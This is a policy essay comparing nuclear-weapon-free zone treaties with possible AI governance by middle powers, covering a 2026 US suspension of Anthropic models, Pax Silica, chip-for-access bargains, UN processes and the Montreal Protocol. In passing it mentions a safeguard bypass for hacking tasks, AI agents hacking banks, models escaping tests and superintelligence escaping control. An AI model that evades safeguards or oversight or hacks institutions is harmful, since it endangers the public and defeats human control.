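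A superpower that expected to build superintelligence within a few years might accept huge economic losses to build it first. Amadori concedes that this is reasonable and says it is why the agreement includes extreme measures. Even if economic isolation failed to stop a programme, it might slow the programme and give members time to prepare military deterrence.

That reply is hard to accept for the countries in this comparison. Members of nuclear-weapon-free zones have promised not to acquire the weapons that would make such deterrence credible against a nuclear power. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, a related European proposal, proposes announcing deliberately ambiguous thresholds, whereas the middle-power agreement calls for clear and automatic ones. Neither approach gives Chile or Indonesia a way to deter the United States.

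Withholding the inputs that take longest to replace, such as lithography machines, also takes longest to affect a developer. A group that waited until superintelligence looked close would therefore be too late for this to work. If it acted now, it would have to persuade voters to pay to prevent a danger that many of them doubt.

### What the June 2026 suspension showed

On 12 June 2026, the US issued an order that led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The order banned foreign users, even those who were in the United States and worked for Anthropic. Officials worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for certain hacking-related tasks, a problem Anthropic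 considered narrow.

The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., according to *After Claude Fable 5 Ban*, and the models were off worldwide within hours. Fable 5 had been on general sale, while only selected customers had Mythos 5. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports a British member of parliament's complaint that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it.

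The controls lasted 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) says that Anthropic promised in return to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. OpenAI meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request.

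The episode was a fairly mild test of dependence. Anthropic's older models and its competitors' products stayed available, so most customers could switch to another model. A ban on all American frontier models would have been far more damaging. Still, foreign governments learned that they could lose a model without warning for reasons unrelated to them.

They also learned that a government can obtain safety promises quickly when it can stop a company's sales. In less than three weeks, the US government got Anthropic to commit to reporting to it, but nothing in the published terms required the company to tell Britain or Kenya about malicious use in those countries.

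Hosting the data centres would not have helped much, because a company has to obey its home government wherever its servers are. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) argues that data centres on French soil might strengthen France's negotiating position but could not prevent the United States from switching off American services.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should develop smaller, more efficient models and build alliances instead of joining an expensive race. Small models would be enough for many public services, but they might not be enough to defend against attackers who had the best American or Chinese models.

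### How the United States organised its suppliers

While Fable 5 was still suspended, the EU joined Pax Silica, an American alliance for AI supply chains. The US State Department had launched it in December 2025 with eleven countries, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*. It aims to reduce dependence on China for the minerals, chips and infrastructure that AI needs.

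Brookings counts 24 signatories to Pax Silica, while Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. By Bean's count, the members now include every main supplier of lithography machines, advanced chips and memory. In June, The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed members including eight of the 20 countries that later signed the September Call, among them Norway and Finland, which launched the Call. Argentina, Costa Rica, Australia, Singapore, the Philippines and Kazakhstan are from four of the five nuclear-weapon-free regions, but no member is from the fifth, Africa.

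The *Pax Silica Declaration* is a short political statement. Its signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and cooperate in protecting sensitive technology, and they promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the whole range of AI technology. Before the June suspension, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said that by signing "we say no to weaponised dependency" (Central Chronicle, *US says 'Pax Silica' declaration rejects weaponised dependency*). The suspension showed that a promise to "endeavor" gives customers little assurance of access.

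France at first opposed the EU joining Pax Silica. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, cites Euronews and reports that French critics saw the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe". The EU joined anyway, perhaps because its members worried about pressure from China as well as from the United States.

A draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August, would go further than the declaration. According to Brookings, it was addressed to the 35 governments that signed a broader American statement on AI in June. Under the draft, a Pax Silica signatory couldn't also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The immediate target was an AI organisation that China founded in July. Kazakhstan had joined both that organisation and Pax Silica. But the wording could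 also cover a sanctions group of middle powers, and possibly a joint AI treaty. Reuters could not establish whether the State Department sent the letter.

#### The San Francisco Declaration

In November 2026 some of the same governments signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, agreeing to treat the security of AI supply chains as a shared responsibility. The State Department listed ten signatories, according to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026): the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and Britain. The Financial Times listed nine, without Singapore, according to InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026). Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign soon afterwards.

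Besides chips, the San Francisco Declaration's definitions cover the parts and raw materials needed for sensitive technologies, as well as ports, power systems and communications. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions. The signatories have no common list of controlled goods and no binding duty to restrict exports to China.

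The funding is uncertain too. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) mentions a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama. Bean puts the Panama project at $50 billion, which is probably an error. Bean also finds few practical results from Pax Silica so far.

A supplier could therefore leave these arrangements without breaking a treaty. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands stay close to the United States mainly because they depend on it for defence and technology, as they did before Pax Silica existed. The new declarations make it more awkward for them to join a group meant to cut off American developers.

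### The case for resilience instead of restraint

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht's objection to domestic rules also covers every other attempt to influence how American and Chinese companies develop AI. He wants middle powers to prepare for AI's effects instead. He says the Conjecture and ControlAI agreement is honest about what stopping superintelligence from outside would require. But he thinks it would be impossible to persuade countries to join, because members would have no way to back out and any member that defected would gain a lot. He also describes the agreement as a threat to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure.

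He thinks milder efforts fail for a related reason. No American government will let foreigners decide how its companies build AI, and a developer that finds a European rule too burdensome can ask Washington for help. Such attempts also harm the cause in the United States, since opponents can describe AI safety as a foreign idea. In middle powers, advocates lose influence if they ask their governments to use scarce bargaining power on a global mission.

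Leicht wants them to work on problems that middle powers can solve themselves. Criminals and terrorists may target rich countries that have been slow to prepare, so governments should invest in defensive technology, which they can link to the rearmament already happening in Europe. They also need an economic plan. If AI replaces workers and the profits go to American companies, a middle power can't tax those profits as easily as the United States can. He adds that countries that feel desperate are more likely to start conflicts or try to halt AI development abruptly.

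These are good reasons to spend more on defence against AI misuse, whatever one thinks of treaties. A Kenyan bank that fixes flaws in its software is safer from every attacker, including a foreign model that escapes from a test. Norway can do the same without any other country's agreement.

The argument is less convincing against modest requests for information. Defending a hospital requires knowing which models have broken into other hospitals, so when buyers use purchasing contracts to ask developers to report break-ins, they build resilience as much as they restrain developers. Leicht himself calls the EU code's safety chapter an effective tool, though he doubts that the EU's transparency rules add much to California's. But reports to California don't automatically reach anyone in Europe.

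Supporters of the sanctions plan would reply that resilience is useless against a superintelligence that its makers can't control. If they are right about the danger, Leicht's programme would protect countries from lesser harms but not from the worst one. He partly allows for this, writing that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage, though using it would be economically suicidal, and that strong middle powers might one day affect AI development again. But middle powers would need to build up that strength first, and supporters of the sanctions plan believe time is running out. The two sides disagree largely about how soon superintelligence will arrive and how likely it is to escape control.

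### Trading chips for access

Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, has proposed a bargain that falls between these positions. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence and the American economy to grow far ahead of all others, but it thinks the United States needs its allies' help to stay ahead of China. It therefore argues that Britain, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan should keep supplying chips and equipment, and in return insist on the same commercial terms American customers get, with comparable access for their armed forces.

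The proposal includes several ways to make the United States keep its side:

- host data centres for frontier developers in exchange for guaranteed access;
- buy large stakes in those companies once they are on the stock market;
- use American AI so widely that cutting off foreign customers would cost the companies a great deal;
- stay on good enough terms with China to make a switch believable.

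The last of these is meant to be the real threat. If Washington withheld its models, allies could sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Forethought admits that this is far outside what governments would consider today. It would also be hard to carry out, because American export rules cover much of the equipment.

A later version of the bargain would let allies install kill switches on American data centres and destroy the centres if the United States broke the deal. Allies would also ask for superintelligence that refuses to help any government attack them or interfere in their affairs. Forethought acknowledges that this refusal would be binding only if the United States could not retrain or replace the system, which would give AI a great deal of power and be very hard for outsiders to verify. Since allies lose bargaining power as the United States pulls ahead, Forethought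 wants them to start now with smaller demands, such as asking to see the rules that govern AI models used by the American government.

Exchanging foreign customers for access to models is more realistic than sanctions because AI companies want the customers and allies want the models. But wide adoption is a doubtful form of leverage, since it makes a cut-off more expensive for the company and also more dangerous for the country that depends on the models.

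The bargain also offers little to Kenya or Peru, which have no chip industry to use as leverage. If each supplier negotiates for itself, the Netherlands and South Korea might get good terms while most zone members get none. Suppliers could ask for benefits that extend to others, such as incident reports sent to every affected country by the developer. The proposal doesn't require this, and a Dutch government under American pressure would probably put Dutch access first.

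A small state may find it easiest to try such a bargain by hosting data centres. Its government could attach a condition to a data centre's permit, much as Rarotonga's members attach conditions to uranium. Norway might ask an American company operating a site with 100,000 chips to reserve 5,000 for public use in an emergency. If an American model became unavailable, hospitals could run an open model on the reserved chips, though it might be worse. Norway would need to own those chips and keep staff who could run them without the company. The company would still have 95,000 chips, so it would have little reason to invest elsewhere instead.

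## Differences between nuclear weapons and AI that drafting cannot remove

Some differences between AI and nuclear weapons would remain however well a region wrote its treaty. Good drafting can close a loophole or add a missing deadline, but it can't change what AI does or how many countries want it.

### Harm from models trained abroad

A nuclear-weapon-free zone reduces the danger of an accident with a weapon stored in the region and of an enemy attack on the base that holds it. A ban on frontier training in Kenya would do much less, because nobody trains frontier models there and a model trained in Texas could break into a Nairobi bank's computers with or without the ban. The problem is worst for superintelligence. The MIRI Technical Governance Team accepts that one reckless project outside its proposed agreement could cancel out every member's caution.

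Nuclear weapons could also harm countries that had none. Fallout from tests crossed oceans, and climate researchers expect soot from a large nuclear war to ruin harvests far from the fighting. The zone treaties left their members exposed to both, but made them less likely to become targets.

Countries without nuclear weapons began acting against fallout before any nuclear-weapon-free zone existed. In 1954 an American test in the Marshall Islands contaminated islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Jawaharlal Nehru, the prime minister of India, which then had no nuclear weapons, called for a halt to testing. Nine years later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. Public alarm about fallout was one of several reasons, and it helped that all three could go on testing underground. AI developers could similarly test risky agents only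 on networks with no route to the internet. Foreign governments have good reason to ask for this, and the research could continue.

Governments could also make developers pay for damage. At a summit in Bridgetown in November 2026, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that a frontier developer should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). A 1972 space convention already requires a state that launches an object to pay for the damage it does on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. When a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and received C$3 million.

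Mottley also wants buyers to have a "kill switch" that cuts off a model in an emergency, as a condition of the sale. Barbados could use the switch on a product it had bought, but not on an AI agent attacking from elsewhere.

The central rule of every zone treaty keeps nuclear weapons out of members' territory, and an equivalent rule for AI is the one least worth copying. Suppose a region expects 100 serious AI incidents over ten years, 70 from products its own institutions buy and 30 from agents or attackers abroad. A ban on local training would prevent none of them. Tests that caught half the faulty products would prevent 35. For the other 65, the region would depend on its own defences and on how developers abroad behave.

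### Giving up something people want

Few members of nuclear-weapon-free zones wanted nuclear weapons, but most governments want AI. Brookings reports that when the UN consulted governments and other groups before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments ranked building their own AI capacity first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first. The Bridgetown summit was about safety, but participants also asked for more computing power. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) describes their proposal for shared regional pools of chips, which would give every country a basic level of access.

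The zones dealt with a milder version of this problem by protecting peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Belfield would do the same for AI by having an international agency spread access to the technology and monitor safeguards. MIRI's team would let members use the coalition's supervised computing clusters for approved purposes and have richer members help poorer ones with the costs.

The zones' promise of peaceful technology was fairly easy to keep. Only four members (Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and South Africa) run nuclear power stations. Most of the others use nuclear science mainly in medicine, farming and research, which rarely require anything close to bomb material. By contrast, over a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026).

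Peaceful and military uses are also harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology, where an inspector can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, adds that nuclear weapons belong to military policy while AI affects almost everything a society does, so governments will struggle to agree on which dangers to address first. McNamara suggests starting with narrow military questions, such as autonomous weapons. That might produce an agreement sooner, but it would not cover the testing accidents that alarmed governments in 2026.

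An AI treaty can't realistically require members to go without the technology, as the zone treaties did, but it can require them to wait until a system has been tested. Even that will burden some countries more than others. A 30-day delay matters little to a hospital in Oslo with plenty of specialists, but it may matter a lot to a rural clinic with no doctor.

Countries would accept testing more easily if it also helped them use AI. In November, the UN panel published a brief on the value of testing models in a country's own languages to find where they "fall short or are unsafe". People who can test models in Swahili can also help a ministry choose and adapt one. A treaty that paid to train these people would serve both the aim that governments ranked first and the aim that everyone else ranked first.

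### What the AI powers would gain

In March 1963, a month before the five Latin American presidents issued their declaration, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Each region that renounced the weapons made that outcome less likely. The nuclear powers disagreed about a great deal, but none wanted 20 more countries to have nuclear weapons.

A promise by Chile not to train frontier models would give Washington very little. The United States and China already have most of the world's AI computing power, so neither has much to fear from a Chilean rival. If Chile also restricted the models it bought, American companies would lose sales. The US government has discouraged other countries from restricting AI. When Jacob Helberg presented an American declaration on AI in June 2026, he said governments should approach the technology "through the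 lens of opportunity" instead of restriction, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

A region could offer something more useful, such as a reliable account of where its chips are. The United States tries to keep its best AI chips out of China and worries that smugglers send them through other countries. A registry with random audits in Malaysia or Kazakhstan would help American officials enforce these restrictions. Belfield proposes a wider exchange, modelled on the NPT, in which only countries that meet international safeguards could import the most advanced chips. Importers would get a secure supply, and the United States could see where the chips went.

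China would lose by this if it relied on any of those routes. During the Cold War, both superpowers could benefit from a ban on bases in Latin America, since each knew the other would have none. A ban on hosting foreign training runs would be less balanced, because American companies rent or plan far more data centres abroad than Chinese ones do.

The AI powers may come to care more about other countries' restraint. As chips and algorithms improve, more countries will be able to train models with abilities that only the leading developers have now, including some that neither Washington nor Beijing would want to spread. For now, though, a region has much less to bargain with than the nuclear-weapon-free zones had. It would do better to offer chip records and incident reports, which are already in demand, than a promise to abstain from frontier training.

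### The missing treaty and inspectorate

Four of the five zone treaties came after the NPT, and all five rely on IAEA inspectors. There is no worldwide treaty on frontier AI models and no agency that can inspect their developers. The UN has so far created one body to assess evidence and another where governments can discuss AI.

A General Assembly resolution of August 2025 created both the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The Assembly then appointed the panel's 40 experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations. The experts serve until February 2029 and assess evidence without recommending policies. Their preliminary report of July 2026 found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise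 to assess frontier models. The panel can describe this problem, but it has no right to enter laboratories.

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. GDN Online reports that the meeting was never intended to produce a treaty. It brought in 111 countries that had never taken part in a discussion on AI before. According to Brookings, the Dialogue's current mandate allows for only one more session, so governments would have to extend the mandate before using the Dialogue for a longer negotiation.

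UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for more at the Bridgetown summit on 23 November, which the UN hosted with Barbados. He called on governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. It would include:

- shared safety measures and common approaches to testing;
- clear safeguards, standards and basic transparency requirements;
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models;
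- help for countries that can't put these into practice alone.

The next day Guterres told the Security Council that governments should use the panel and the Dialogue to agree on baselines for frontier models and ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He argued that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account. Regulators in those industries can ground an aircraft or close a reactor, but the UN has no similar power over AI. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so nearly all of the one-year period before the deadline will fall under his successor.

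Governments also disagree about how much the UN should do. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that in late November a General Assembly committee approved a draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected. The draft would confirm that the UN can host talks between governments about civilian AI, which is a modest step. By contrast, nobody in the Assembly voted against the Latin American nuclear-weapon-free zone project in 1963. China has been more open to international oversight than the United States. In September, the same week that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face addressed the Security Council, the United States rejected international controls while China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears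 AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

The history of the first zone is more encouraging because it shows that a region can act before a global treaty is in place. Latin American governments signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco in February 1967, more than a year before the NPT opened for signature. Mexico accepted IAEA safeguards under the regional treaty in 1968, two years before the NPT took effect. But Mexico could rely on an agency that already existed. The United States and the Soviet Union had both helped create the IAEA in 1957, four years after President Eisenhower proposed it.

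The lack of an inspectorate is therefore a bigger problem than the lack of a treaty. A region can train its own testers for products on sale, but it can't send inspectors into a Californian company without American consent. Guterres's framework would be useful even if it produced only common test methods, because small countries could rely on each other's results, but it would not give them the access that IAEA inspectors have.

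### Years of negotiation, months of progress

McNamara notes that governments took about 25 years after nuclear weapons appeared to negotiate the NPT and bring it into force. The zones took from a few years to several decades. The scientific panel cites a study which finds that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete is doubling every four to seven months. The table shows how much longer those tasks would become during a negotiation if that trend continued.

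| Length of negotiation | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| Five months, as for the nuclear accident convention after Chernobyl | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
| One year, Guterres's deadline | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 14 months, as for the landmine ban | 4 times | 11 times |
| Four years, as for Tlatelolco | 116 times | 4,096 times |

The extrapolation in the last row could easily be wrong, and AI that can complete longer tasks is not necessarily more dangerous. But even on the slower trend, the length of task AI can complete would grow from one hour to more than three while governments worked on Guterres's framework. On Epoch AI's figures, drafters who begin when a closed model first shows a dangerous ability may also have only about half a year before anyone can download a model with a similar ability.

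Policymakers need evidence to make good decisions, but if they wait for better evidence, it may come too late to act on. The panel calls this an "evidence dilemma".

The nuclear zones had an easier time partly because their central prohibition did not depend on how powerful a bomb was. AI changes so quickly that a treaty with a fixed list of banned capabilities might be obsolete before it took effect. A treaty about reporting, testing and shutdown could last much longer, which is a reason to choose those duties first. For example, a developer can report a break-in within 72 hours whether the model that caused it can work without help for an hour or a month. The convention on reporting nuclear accidents adopted after Chernobyl also shows that governments can agree quickly after a disaster when the duty is simple and nobody has to give up a weapon.

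### Where AI may be the easier case

In some ways, AI is easier to regulate than nuclear weapons. Several steps in making advanced chips depend on only a few companies, so governments have fewer places to watch than nuclear inspectors do. Belfield estimated in 2024 that rules for frontier models would have to cover only five to ten of the world's biggest companies. That advantage depends on training remaining enormously expensive, and it will disappear if better algorithms let small companies do the same work.

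Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the 2026 General Assembly, compared with three in 2017. A speech commits a government to little, but a group looking for members no longer has to explain why the subject matters.

AI's most unusual advantage is that many of its developers are asking for coordination. Some of the scientists who built the first atomic bombs did campaign for international control, but Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb, went to the Senate in 1963 to oppose the test ban. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers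 across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for slowing AI development if that became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. They were especially worried about AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control them. Experts told Nolan that a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less careful rivals, so the companies want a neutral party to verify that all of them are slowing down together.

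Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. Suppose two developers each gain 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one slows down, it gains nothing and its rival gains 4. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and gain 1 instead of 3. A penalty of 2 for racing would lead both to slow down. If its rival slowed down, a developer would gain 3 by also slowing down but only 2 by racing. If its rival raced, it would gain nothing by slowing down but lose 1 by racing.

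States without frontier developers could impose part of that penalty by closing their markets to companies that raced. President Macron told the Bridgetown summit that market access should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call, which he said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. But these states can penalise racing only if they can detect it, which would require information from the companies or their home governments.

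The developers' statement is good evidence that some people inside the companies would welcome rules, but weaker evidence that they would welcome rules from Kenya or Norway, since they addressed their request to Washington. They might still help a regional group as advisers, or as allies in persuading their employers to sign an AI protocol.

### The Montreal Protocol and the landmine ban

Two treaties outside the nuclear field may be better models. One is the Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in September 1987 to protect the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs did the same damage wherever a factory released them, so a CFC-free region could not have protected itself. From 1990, members banned CFC imports from countries outside the agreement, and they later banned exports to those countries. Outsiders could avoid these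 bans by showing that they followed the rules anyway. Some countries, including South Korea, joined partly to protect their trade, and every UN member eventually joined. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and money from a common fund.

The protocol also lets members respond to rapid change. They can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the new limits then bind all members without further ratification. An AI group could adopt the same rule for updating its definition of a frontier model and its tests.

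The trade measures worked because the United States and the European Community, which made and used most of the world's CFCs, were part of the agreement, and because industry could develop substitutes. States without frontier developers are mostly customers. Banning all American and Chinese models would leave them without an equally good substitute, but if they banned only untested models, the same companies could supply tested versions.

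The landmine ban is a better precedent for how to start. A group of like-minded states wrote it quickly, without waiting for the great powers. It also influenced the United States for a time. In 2014 the United States promised to follow most of the treaty's rules outside the Korean peninsula. It dropped that policy in 2020 and restored it in 2022, but sent mines to Ukraine in 2024. Members benefited even without American support because they cleared mines from their own fields and destroyed their own stocks, but a group of states setting AI norms would have no comparable stockpile to destroy.

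The Montreal Protocol is therefore a better overall precedent for AI than the nuclear-weapon-free zone treaties, because it dealt with a useful product whose harm crossed borders, and it used trade to change how outsiders behaved. It also avoided starting with too small a group, since it could not take effect until countries with at least two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption had joined. A group regulating AI could similarly measure its share of frontier developers' sales and start its ban on untested models only when that share was large enough that a company would rather test its models than leave the market.
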